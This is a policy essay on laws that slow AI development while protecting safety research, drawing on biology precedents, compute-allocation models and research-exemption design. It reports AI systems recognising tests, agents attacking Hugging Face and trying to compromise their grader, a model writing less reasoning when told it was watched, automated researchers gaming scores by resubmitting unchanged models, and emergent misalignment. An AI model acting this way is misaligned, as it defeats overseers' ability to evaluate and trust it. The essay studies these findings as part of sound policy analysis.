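In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might end up with a gene that caused cancer or made it resistant to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general, but most other work could go on.

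By most accounts, scientists respected the request, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, though they still wanted to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the NIH turned these principles into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment.

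The delay is hard to measure because the technique was so new that there was no established rate of research for comparison. It can't have been very long for most of the field, since scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978 and patients were using it in the early 1980s.

The safety research from this episode resembles what supporters of an AI slowdown hope for. At Asilomar, scientists discussed using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss spent about a year breeding such a strain, and the work was much harder than people had expected. The NIH approved the strain in 1976. Researchers could then do experiments that would have been riskier with ordinary bacteria, and the strict guidelines had given them a strong reason to want it.

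The NIH guidelines did push some work abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the guidelines required a level of containment it couldn't easily get at home. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines restricted much less, and finished first. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated.

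### What do the cases support?

A restriction seems to keep slowing research only while researchers can't replace what it takes away. Donors could replace federal stem-cell money within a few years, but labs had no lawful substitute for permission to keep anthrax, so the extra costs lasted. Rich institutions also found substitutes most easily, much as large firms coped best with European privacy law. A broad rule that companies can get around by spending money may therefore slow everyone except the frontier developers.

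The cases are some evidence that protective research can grow under a restrictive law, but mainly when it is funded. Congress put large sums into biodefence while it regulated the field, so a legislature that passed only the restrictions could not expect the same result.

Exemptions worked reasonably well in the gain-of-function pause, where ten of 21 projects resumed, because officials could study each project and decide whether it was protective. They could hardly have done this for every experiment by the 13,000 people under the select-agent rules, which relied on general categories instead. Regulators who wanted to exempt AI safety research would also have to choose between judging each project and defining a general category that companies might abuse.

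The three rules that were about danger all came to target it more closely. This took seven months for Asilomar, three years for the gain-of-function advisers, and eight years for the select-agent programme, counting from the 2002 law to Obama's order. A broad halt can therefore be a useful stopgap while experts work out something better. But legislators should expect the stopgap to last much longer than planned, and some never get narrower. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials that Grace described lasted about three decades.

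A list of regulated materials can also be too broad and too narrow at once. Scientists complained about strict rules for the milder germs, while the rules left out some dangerous material. The select-agent list covers synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that it covers only whole viral genomes. Someone could order a shorter dangerous sequence without falling under the rules. A limit on chips could similarly burden harmless AI systems while missing a small but dangerous one.

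### How well does the analogy with AI hold?

Private companies do nearly all frontier AI research, so a rule that worked only through federal grants, as two of the four did, would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic. Stem-cell researchers got around their rule with private money, which wouldn't help against a legal limit on compute that also bound private companies, so their recovery is a poor guide to how companies would respond to such a limit. The select-agent laws are a better comparison because they apply to everyone, with prison sentences for serious offences, and cover physical things that inspectors can find. But a biologist can grow more anthrax from a small sample and isolate some listed germs from nature. Nobody can make advanced AI chips that way, so a chip limit might be harder to evade.

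The rules for biologists also restricted the dangerous materials directly, whereas a data-centre limit restricts equipment that all AI researchers use. The equivalent in biology would have been to ration microscopes after the anthrax letters. That would have slowed cancer research as well as anthrax research, and anthrax laboratories with enough microscopes would have carried on.

Safety research overlaps with capability research even more than vaccine research overlaps with the study of deadly germs. The same people often do both, using the same models and chips. Officials can recognise a vaccine as a separate product, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. MERS researchers faced a similar overlap when they needed a more infectious virus to test a vaccine. Such overlap would probably be more common in AI, so the ten exemptions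 are weaker evidence than they first appear.

The biological cases also provide little evidence about overhang. No rush of research followed the end of the gain-of-function pause, and two of the paused projects took more than another year to restart. But the supply of a vital input was not doubling every six months while those scientists waited. An AI company that came out of a three-year pause with many more chips would be in a very different position.

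Finally, no one measured how much catastrophic risk the rules avoided in any of these cases. The closest evidence concerns the select agents. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Only one loss turned out to be real, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample by accident. That is reassuring, but thefts were also rare before the laws. The spores in the 2001 letters also seem to have come from a federal laboratory, where the culprit may well have had permission to handle them.

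The other two rules that were about danger are just as hard to judge. The experiments that the gain-of-function pause stopped caused no pandemic, but most likely they wouldn't have caused one anyway. The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be largely exaggerated, so the 1974 halt may not have prevented any disaster. But the halt did little harm, and Berg and his colleagues couldn't have known in advance that the fears were exaggerated.

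## Can a law slow AI and still protect safety research?

A pause lowers risk mainly because safety researchers keep learning while it lasts. If a law stops their work too, most of the benefit disappears. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. In the model, the speed of learning depends partly on s, the share of a company's compute that goes to safety research:

learning multiplier = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

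The first half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. The multiplier is 1 at the usual safety share of 5 per cent, and 0.5 if the company gives all its compute to customers. If the company instead moves the 50 per cent it normally uses for capability research into safety research, the safety share rises to 55 per cent and the multiplier to 2.16.

As before, the saving from the first month of a pause is the knowledge gained times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of the model in use:

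0.0861 × multiplier × 1.386 − 0.0024

| Use of compute during the pause | Learning multiplier | Hazard saved by the first month | Probability of catastrophe after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 1 | 0.117 | 40% |
| Capability researchers' compute moves to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | 15% |

In the last column, the company is assumed to follow its original path after the pause. At full speed, that path has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan gives the figures in the lower two rows. The top row's saving and risk are not in the paper but follow from the same formulas.

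The least useful of these pauses is the easiest to enforce. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute for inference, or running finished models for customers. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training or improving a model. The group sees this as a stopgap. Getting the benefit in the bottom row would also require inspectors to check that compute labelled as safety research was really being used for it.

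A small exemption could still achieve a lot. In the formula, the first 5 per cent of compute for safety research adds 0.06 to the month's saving, and the next 50 per cent adds only 0.14. Per unit of compute, the first 5 per cent therefore adds about four times as much. This ratio depends on Gan's illustrative assumption about diminishing returns, but a legislature that can protect only a little safety research should probably still do so.

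Many broad laws let companies decide which work to cut. If a power shortage leaves a company with fewer chips than it planned, its managers decide whether customers, capability researchers or safety researchers get less computing power, and safety research brings in the least money. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

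*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions this pledge alongside a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A law could make such pledges binding, but someone would have to decide which research counts as safety research.

### Why is safety research hard to define?

The best-known example of the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down precisely. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*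 (2023) cites a 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that counted reward learning, the field that includes RLHF, among the top three areas of AI safety.

RLHF also made language models far more useful, more honest and much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT followed that November. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) cites experiments in which a model trained with RLHF beat the original on virtually all evaluations.

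Safety research can speed up AI even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a simpler alternative to RLHF and reports a significant improvement in safety with no significant change in capabilities. But it acknowledges that an easier method could make chatbots more usable, create more hype and attract more investment in AI.

Safety research can also make AI more capable, a side effect that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls "capabilities externalities". One of its examples is work on truthfulness, since a model with more knowledge can give more true answers. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both safety and capability, and preferably avoid work that raises general capability, because a project can improve a safety score without lowering total risk.

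In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how far safety scores follow capability. They combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Scores for alignment, truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks mostly rose with capability. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were much less closely related to it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and the risk of helping with weapons.

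A company could therefore meet a legal requirement to improve many safety scores just by training a bigger model. But the correlations compare finished models, so they don't show that safety research usually makes models more capable. A stronger model could score better on truthfulness even if nobody had researched truthfulness.

Later evidence gives more reason to distrust the scores. In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation group Apollo Research both reported that models could often tell when their behaviour was being tested, so a good result may partly reflect that ability. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. These agents were very capable, so general progress had clearly not made them safe. Some safety research must aim at problems that greater capability doesn't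 solve, and a law needs a way to identify that research.

### Four tests and three hard cases

Suppose a law limits the compute that companies may use for AI research and exempts safety research. Three projects would be hard to classify.

- A safety team builds an interpretability tool that shows which training examples gave a model a habit of deceiving people. Engineers find that the tool also shows which examples teach the model nothing. They drop those examples and train the next model faster.
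- Testers want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A few questions won't settle this, because a determined criminal might give the model tools or extra training. The testers have to do the same, so they may create the dangerous ability they are looking for.
- A company runs thousands of copies of its best model to invent and test alignment methods. The same copies could invent better training methods.

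Officials could judge these projects by their purpose, by their method, by who carries them out, or by whether the company publishes the results.

| Test | Interpretability tool | Test for dangerous capabilities | AI that does alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Passes, despite the faster training | Passes | Passes if officials believe the company |
| Method | Passes if the list includes interpretability | May fail, because it involves extra training | Unclear, because the methods overlap |
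| Who does it | Passes if a safety team built it | Passes at an approved institute | Passes if a safety team runs the copies |
| Publication | Passes, but rivals can train faster too | Fails without an exception | Passes, if anyone can check so much output |

A purpose test gives sensible answers when people are honest. Some AI researchers have already tried a voluntary version by adding a checklist to their papers about the balance between safety and capability. One question is how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper, answers that it "mainly improves transparency and control". The answers in *The Expertise Problem* (2022) are less clear-cut. The paper aims to make RLHF more capable so that RLHF works better on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, but it accepts that this might also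 contribute to other gains in capability.

These researchers volunteered awkward facts when little depended on the answer, but a company that stood to gain thousands of chips would have its lawyers write the answers. Tax relief for research gives some idea of what might happen. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17 per cent of the relief it gave for research and development in 2020–21. Inspectors could check internal messages and which team asked for a project, but they would still have trouble classifying the interpretability tool, because its builders sincerely wanted to find deception and their colleagues used it to train models faster.

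Under a method test, officials would exempt research that uses techniques on a list. Techniques are easier to check than intentions, but a list can go out of date quickly. A legislature that asked experts for a list in early 2022 would have had good reason to include reward learning. Doing so would have exempted a central part of the work that produced ChatGPT later that year.

A legal test based on who does the research would help most with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. Frontier developers already work with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. A law could allow that centre and a few approved institutes to do whatever training these evaluations require.

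This approach works much less well inside AI companies. Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that safety proponents had founded the best capability companies for safety reasons. A company can also move a capability researcher to the safety team without changing the researcher's work. An exemption only for independent institutes would leave out many of the people who know frontier models best, and it might also leave out a student with a good idea but no approved employer.

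A publication test does not depend on motives or job titles, but it works poorly for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Publishing every task and answer from a pathogen evaluation could help someone make the pathogen, or let a company train its next model to pass. Some alignment methods also have harmful uses. *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment research could help censors, warns of deliberate misuse but opposes halting the research because AI systems without safeguards would be more dangerous.

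The most workable approach is probably to let approved institutes test for dangerous capabilities and to rely mainly on publication for other safety research. Judging projects one at a time, as officials did during the gain-of-function pause, would be impractical in a company with thousands of AI researchers.

### Research exemptions in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts work done before a product goes on the market.

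Neither exemption distinguishes safety research from capability research. This does little harm in the AI Act, because the Act mainly regulates products. But if a legislature copied Article 2(8) into a law meant to slow AI research, a company could escape the law by calling its training of the most powerful model in the world development before a release.

Article 2(6) is narrower, but its exemption for models built solely for research would not cover much of the safety research that matters. A model that a company builds to sell wouldn't qualify, even if the company's safety team studies it every day. A model that a university trains to study deception could qualify, but the university would usually have far less compute than the company.

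The exemptions also don't provide the chips and model access that a safety researcher under a compute limit needs. They only remove legal duties, which is enough for someone whose main problem is paperwork. Carlsmith makes a similar point about automated alignment research. If companies are to do a great deal of it during a slowdown, the rules have to provide enough compute to run the AI systems doing the research and allow access to models that are good enough for the job. He regards alignment research on real AI systems as the key goal of restraint, so a law that only stops development would fail to achieve much of its purpose.

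Some people who favour a halt would not exempt alignment research from it. Carlsmith describes the view that this research is so unlikely to succeed, or so likely to produce breakthroughs in capability, that nobody should do it during a pause. People who hold this view might use the time to enhance human intelligence instead, so that smarter people could work on alignment later. Carlsmith thinks biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, and he doubts that a halt could last that long.

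### Safe harbours for outside testers

Outside researchers can find dangerous faults with little compute because they mostly test models that companies have already built. But a company can sue them or close their accounts. A tester has to ask a chatbot for instructions for a weapon to find out whether it will give them, and asking usually breaks the company's terms of use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest testing from lawsuits if the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security weaknesses. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts for such testing. The most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, a power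 Meta and Anthropic held at the time.

Governments have been slow to provide this protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people who get around technical barriers to test generative AI. The EU went further in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

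A slowdown law could create a new risk for the same researchers. If it required a licence for certain experiments, a tester who gave a model extra training without one might commit an offence, and a promise from the company wouldn't prevent a prosecution. To protect them, the legislature would have to put a safe harbour in the law.

Safe harbours also do little for research on models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be better placed to study those models because they would work inside the company. But the company would have to invite them or be legally required to admit them, whereas a safe harbour would protect outside researchers the company would never have invited.

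Companies may also want legal protection. If rivals agreed to move researchers from capabilities work to safety work, a court could treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight says that existing American safe harbours, including a law on cooperative research, only partly protect such agreements. A law requiring the move would remove most of this uncertainty.

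### Can publication replace a definition?

AI Futures Project proposes a rule that largely removes the need to define safety research. In its example, each frontier company must use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. The company must publish all the code and outputs from the transparent research, with limited exceptions. Outside auditors with extensive access check how the company divides its compute and whether it has published the work, so they don't have to decide whether each experiment concerns safety.

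The rule relies on competition. A company could use the 25 per cent to look for a better training method, but it would have much less reason to do so because its rivals would get the method free. Outside researchers could also read the code, and would notice if a supposed safety project was training a stronger model.

Under these floors, the scenario that takes 18 months at full speed would take 33 months by Gan's formula for research speed. The next table shows what would happen if some of the safety compute went to capability research instead. A learning multiplier of 1 again means safety research runs at its usual speed.

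| Share of "safety" compute that goes to capability research | Months to finish | Learning multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 1.62 |
| A fifth | 28.2 | 1.50 |
| Half | 24.4 | 1.29 |
| All | 21.0 | 0.50 |

If a company diverts a fifth of its safety compute to capabilities research, its safety researchers still learn almost as fast, but the scenario ends five months sooner. The company can therefore escape much of the delay without neglecting safety research. If some projects advance both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did, the diversion may not slow safety research at all.

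A company could try to do this without breaking the publication rule. It could pursue the discoveries most valuable to itself, such as a training method that works best with its private data. It could use the published compute to rule out bad ideas and its remaining 5 per cent to develop the good ones. If the law allowed six months before publication, the company could exploit each discovery alone during that time. It could also hide a useful result in millions of pages of output that nobody had time to read.

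The limited exceptions are another weakness. A company has good reasons to keep some security work and pathogen tests secret, but it could give the same reasons for research it merely wanted to hide from rivals. The 70 per cent for customers also needs checking, because an apparently independent customer could buy access to the company's models, use them to do AI research, and sell the results back.

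As a backstop, AI Futures Project proposes that the government test what frontier models can do, ideally with some private benchmarks that companies couldn't prepare for, and raise or lower the floors in response. These tests could catch a company that slowly shifted safety compute into capability research. They would be less useful against a sudden advance, because officials would see it only after the company had achieved it.

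Measurement would also help if honest safety research turned out to speed up AI. In Gan's tests, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before it knows how safety research works, as long as the research doesn't also advance capability. If the research does advance capability, what the regulator learns changes which shares it can safely set, and a law with permanent percentages would prevent it from adjusting them.

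Publication wouldn't stop a company that resented the rule from spending its 25 per cent on easy experiments that helped nobody, and Gan's multiplier assumes that companies wouldn't do this. But publication would at least let other researchers see the waste, and it would give them results and code they could use, which might be valuable even if the rule barely slowed anyone. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that such publication was once normal in the industry. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed work in 2022 on how capability depends on compute, data and design.

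Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would go beyond the safety share. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. That would remove the incentive to mislabel capability research. It would also reveal every capability discovery to rivals, which would be much easier to accept under an international agreement than under one country's law.

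AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader's comment on its site disputes the legal basis, noting that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, large training runs or capability caps. The government would have to broadly interpret an emergency power that nobody has used to control the pace of a technology. Compute floors would therefore have a much stronger legal basis if Congress passed them.

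### Restricting the dangerous work instead

A legislature could define the research it wants less of, rather than the research it wants to protect. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources either to running more AI for customers and developing new applications, or to making automated research safer and society more resilient.

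This is a big help to researchers with unusual ideas, because work is allowed unless officials have identified it as dangerous. A student wouldn't need to prove that a new interpretability method counts as safety research. But officials may fail to identify a danger in time. They also still need to define safety work to decide who has earned the incentive, although a mistake there would do less harm than a mistake in an exemption from a strict limit.

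### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or capability researchers. If it comes from customers, a law can protect safety research without slowing AI. In Gan's example, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of their average use over the scenario, and safety researchers get most of the extra compute early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well reduces the chance by less than one further percentage point.

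This comparison challenges the view that safety researchers need a slowdown above all. It depends on the same guesses about their productivity, and a year's pause in which safety research continues as usual reduces the risk further. But it suggests that even if a legislature couldn't slow AI research, a law reserving compute for safety research would still be worth passing.

Taking the compute from capability researchers gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model. It also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will free up once the company has built its final model. Gan finds that taking the compute from customers instead sacrifices less if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the final model is built. In the example, they would get 95 per cent if they could use all the freed chips and 45 per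 cent if they could use none.

The answer can change when a company spends most of its compute on research. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier company spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. When research has such a large share, taking a given amount of compute from capability research causes less delay. Gan concludes that such a company should take the compute from capability research, even if customers could eventually use every freed chip.

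### Approvals and untried methods

An exemption can discourage new safety ideas if researchers have to apply for it. Belrose warned in the 2023 debate that approvals would slow safety research in general. A related objection is that approvals would slow the most original safety research the most.

Suppose a team can choose between two methods. The familiar one has a 50 per cent chance of working and would remove 10 per cent of later hazard if it did, an average of 5 per cent. The new one has only a 20 per cent chance of working but would remove 40 per cent, an average of 8 per cent, so the team should try it. Now suppose officials approve 90 per cent of applications for the familiar method but only 40 per cent for the new one, because they don't know how to assess it. The averages fall to 4.5 and 3.2 per cent, and the team does better with the familiar method, even though officials haven't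 banned anything and each refusal may look reasonable.

Nuclear power offers an example of the burden. NuScale designed a small reactor that can shut down and cool itself without operators, outside power or extra water. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for American approval. It applied at the end of 2016, and the regulator certified the design in January 2023. Any careful company would have done some of that engineering anyway, but a firm with an equally safe idea and less money might never have applied.

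AI safety researchers would have the same difficulty if they needed permission for every large training run. For example, they might want to train a model from scratch in a way that makes its reasoning easier to read. To find out whether this works at full size, they would have to build the sort of model that the law restricts. Officials would be right to worry about such a model, but refusing permission could leave everyone with models that are harder to understand.

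A legislature could exempt small experiments and set a deadline for decisions on large ones. The exemption would also help capability researchers, because Barnett found that about half of the past techniques he studied needed no more than eight modern chips. The deadline might lead overworked officials to refuse whatever they hadn't had time to understand, unless the law treated a missed deadline as approval. Compute floors with publication largely avoid this problem, because a safety team could use its share for an untried method without first persuading an official that it would work. A separate limit on dangerous models could still require approval for the largest experiments.

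## Does safety research need the stronger models that the law delays?

Gan's example of a year-long pause assumes that safety researchers learn at a steady rate, whatever models they have. But they may learn mainly from the newest models, by studying them or using them as assistants. If so, a law that delays the next model by a year also delays what they would learn from it. When the model arrives, they are hardly better prepared than they would have been without the law.

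Suppose researchers learn something about safety each month from the models they already have, and something more from each advance in capability. A slowdown gives them more months to learn from existing models but doesn't add any advances. At full speed, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, or 1.55 over the 18 months of Gan's scenario. The next table shows what happens if a law doubles the time each advance takes.

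| Share of learning that comes from advances | Knowledge by the final model | Fall in hazard from a month's use of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 79% |
| Half | 2.33 | 54% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.71 | 14% |
| All | 1.55 | 0% |

In the last row, researchers learn nothing extra from the slowdown, and people live with every dangerous model for twice as long. State hazard and step hazard are equal in the full-speed scenario, so doubling the time doubles the state hazard and raises the total by half. Near the end, where most of the danger lies, the law lowers the total hazard only if at least about a quarter of the learning comes from time alone.

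### Faults that only strong models have

Some faults appear only in more capable models. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which could recognise a test around half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour in a model too weak to recognise a test.

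Amodei makes the same point about 2023 with his comparison to bacteria. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei argues that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or run cyberattacks. This supports the objection for 2023 but weakens it for today, because if current models already show the faults that matter, researchers have plenty to study without the next model. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as wanting the extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability".

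Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, researchers could keep studying the current ones. Outside researchers might even get access to stronger models without anyone training a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. A legislature could require companies to let safety researchers use the unreleased models.

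### AI systems that do safety research

Newer models may matter even more for doing safety research than as subjects of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether the company's Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

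1. Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. Another copy checked the code. It rejected methods that imitated a stronger model or trained on the test questions.
3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one that the method closed, averaged so that no progress on one test made the whole score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.
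5. The copies shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that was hidden from the copies. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, both of which favor the AI. But the AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person. They did no better when they started from a human idea.

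The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported method. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only faults that someone already knows how to measure, and it didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

The study gives the objection some support, since a strong model did work that would otherwise have needed scarce people. However, a law that delays the next model would still leave Opus 4.8 available. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take only about 75 hours on one chip, so a halt on new data centres would hardly prevent this kind of research. All the main results come from Opus 4.8, so they don't show how much more a newer model would achieve.

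In a smaller experiment, a weaker model helped to align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on a general capability index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So safety researchers may not need the next model's help to prepare for it, at least if it is only a little stronger.

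Much of alignment research is harder to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The company would then trust a model it had failed to align. If people have to check such work slowly and carefully, extra time is valuable even when AI does most of the research.

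Stronger models also speed up capability research, possibly more than they speed up safety research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability researchers get feedback more easily. Mowshowitz reports that METR studied Anthropic in detail and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If a new model doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, safety researchers will get a quarter less done between capability advances than they did before.

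### What small and old models can teach

Chen and colleagues' results also count against the objection, because the models they improved in their main experiments had only about two to seven billion parameters. Many of the successful ideas were old too. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods built on a technique published in 2023. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran each version only once. Some knowledge from earlier models was evidently still useful in 2026.

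Another example began with a larger model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then nine months old, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so studying it now takes much less computing power.

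But researchers can't use small models to study faults that those models don't have. A model 4.7 times as large as one of Chen's targets is still tiny by frontier standards, and Chen and colleagues worry about faults so minor in weak models that nobody has built a test for them. Safety researchers probably need strong models to discover some problems, but can often use small ones to find the causes and try out fixes. If so, a slowdown would still help them, but less than it would if they learned at a constant rate.

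### When should a pause begin?

If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, it might be better to pause later. Gan examines this by changing two assumptions. The first change makes a month of safety research three times as productive by the end of the scenario. The second means that half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last. The company pauses for 12 months, moves its capability-research compute to safety, and then follows its original path a year late. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in every row.

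| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the productivity of safety research doesn't by itself justify waiting, partly because most of the increase comes very late. By month 9.2, the company is only about 18 per cent of the way to the final model, and safety research is about 22 per cent more productive than at the start.

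Waiting makes sense only if early knowledge also goes out of date. On the assumptions in the last row, pausing at month 9.2 instead of immediately gives researchers about 39 per cent more knowledge that still applies to the final model. But the company has less protection for the models it builds before the pause, and it has a more dangerous model in use during the pause. Overall, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 30 per cent to 27. The case for waiting would be stronger if productivity rose tenfold rather than threefold.

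Starting a pause too late can increase the risk, because the model in use is already very dangerous by then. If safety research stays equally productive and its knowledge lasts, an extra month of pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9 when safety research keeps its usual share of compute. The limit is month 16.7 if safety research takes over the compute from capability research, and month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

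A government that aims for month 9.2 but starts nine months early therefore loses about three percentage points, while starting eight months late may make things worse. At full speed, the company covers the second half of the capability range in about three months, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger could easily act too late.

A limit on monthly hazard can make the timing harder still. If the limit is 0.15 a month and the assumptions in the last row hold, the 12-month pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, researchers don't learn enough that still applies to the final models, and if it begins later, the hazard has already gone over the limit.

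Gan also tested ten versions of how safety research might work. Compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved research compute to safety lowered it by 21 to 68. The effect of a research-model lag, which adds most of its delay late, ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. These results favour starting early when a government doesn't know how safety research works.

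### Slow now or save the slowdown?

Amodei wants companies to slow down now, because he thinks current models are good enough to learn from and dangerous ones may come soon. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, thinks the ability to slow down later matters more than slowing down today. A government that took his view would start building the means to slow AI now, such as inspections and legal powers, and use them when models became more dangerous.

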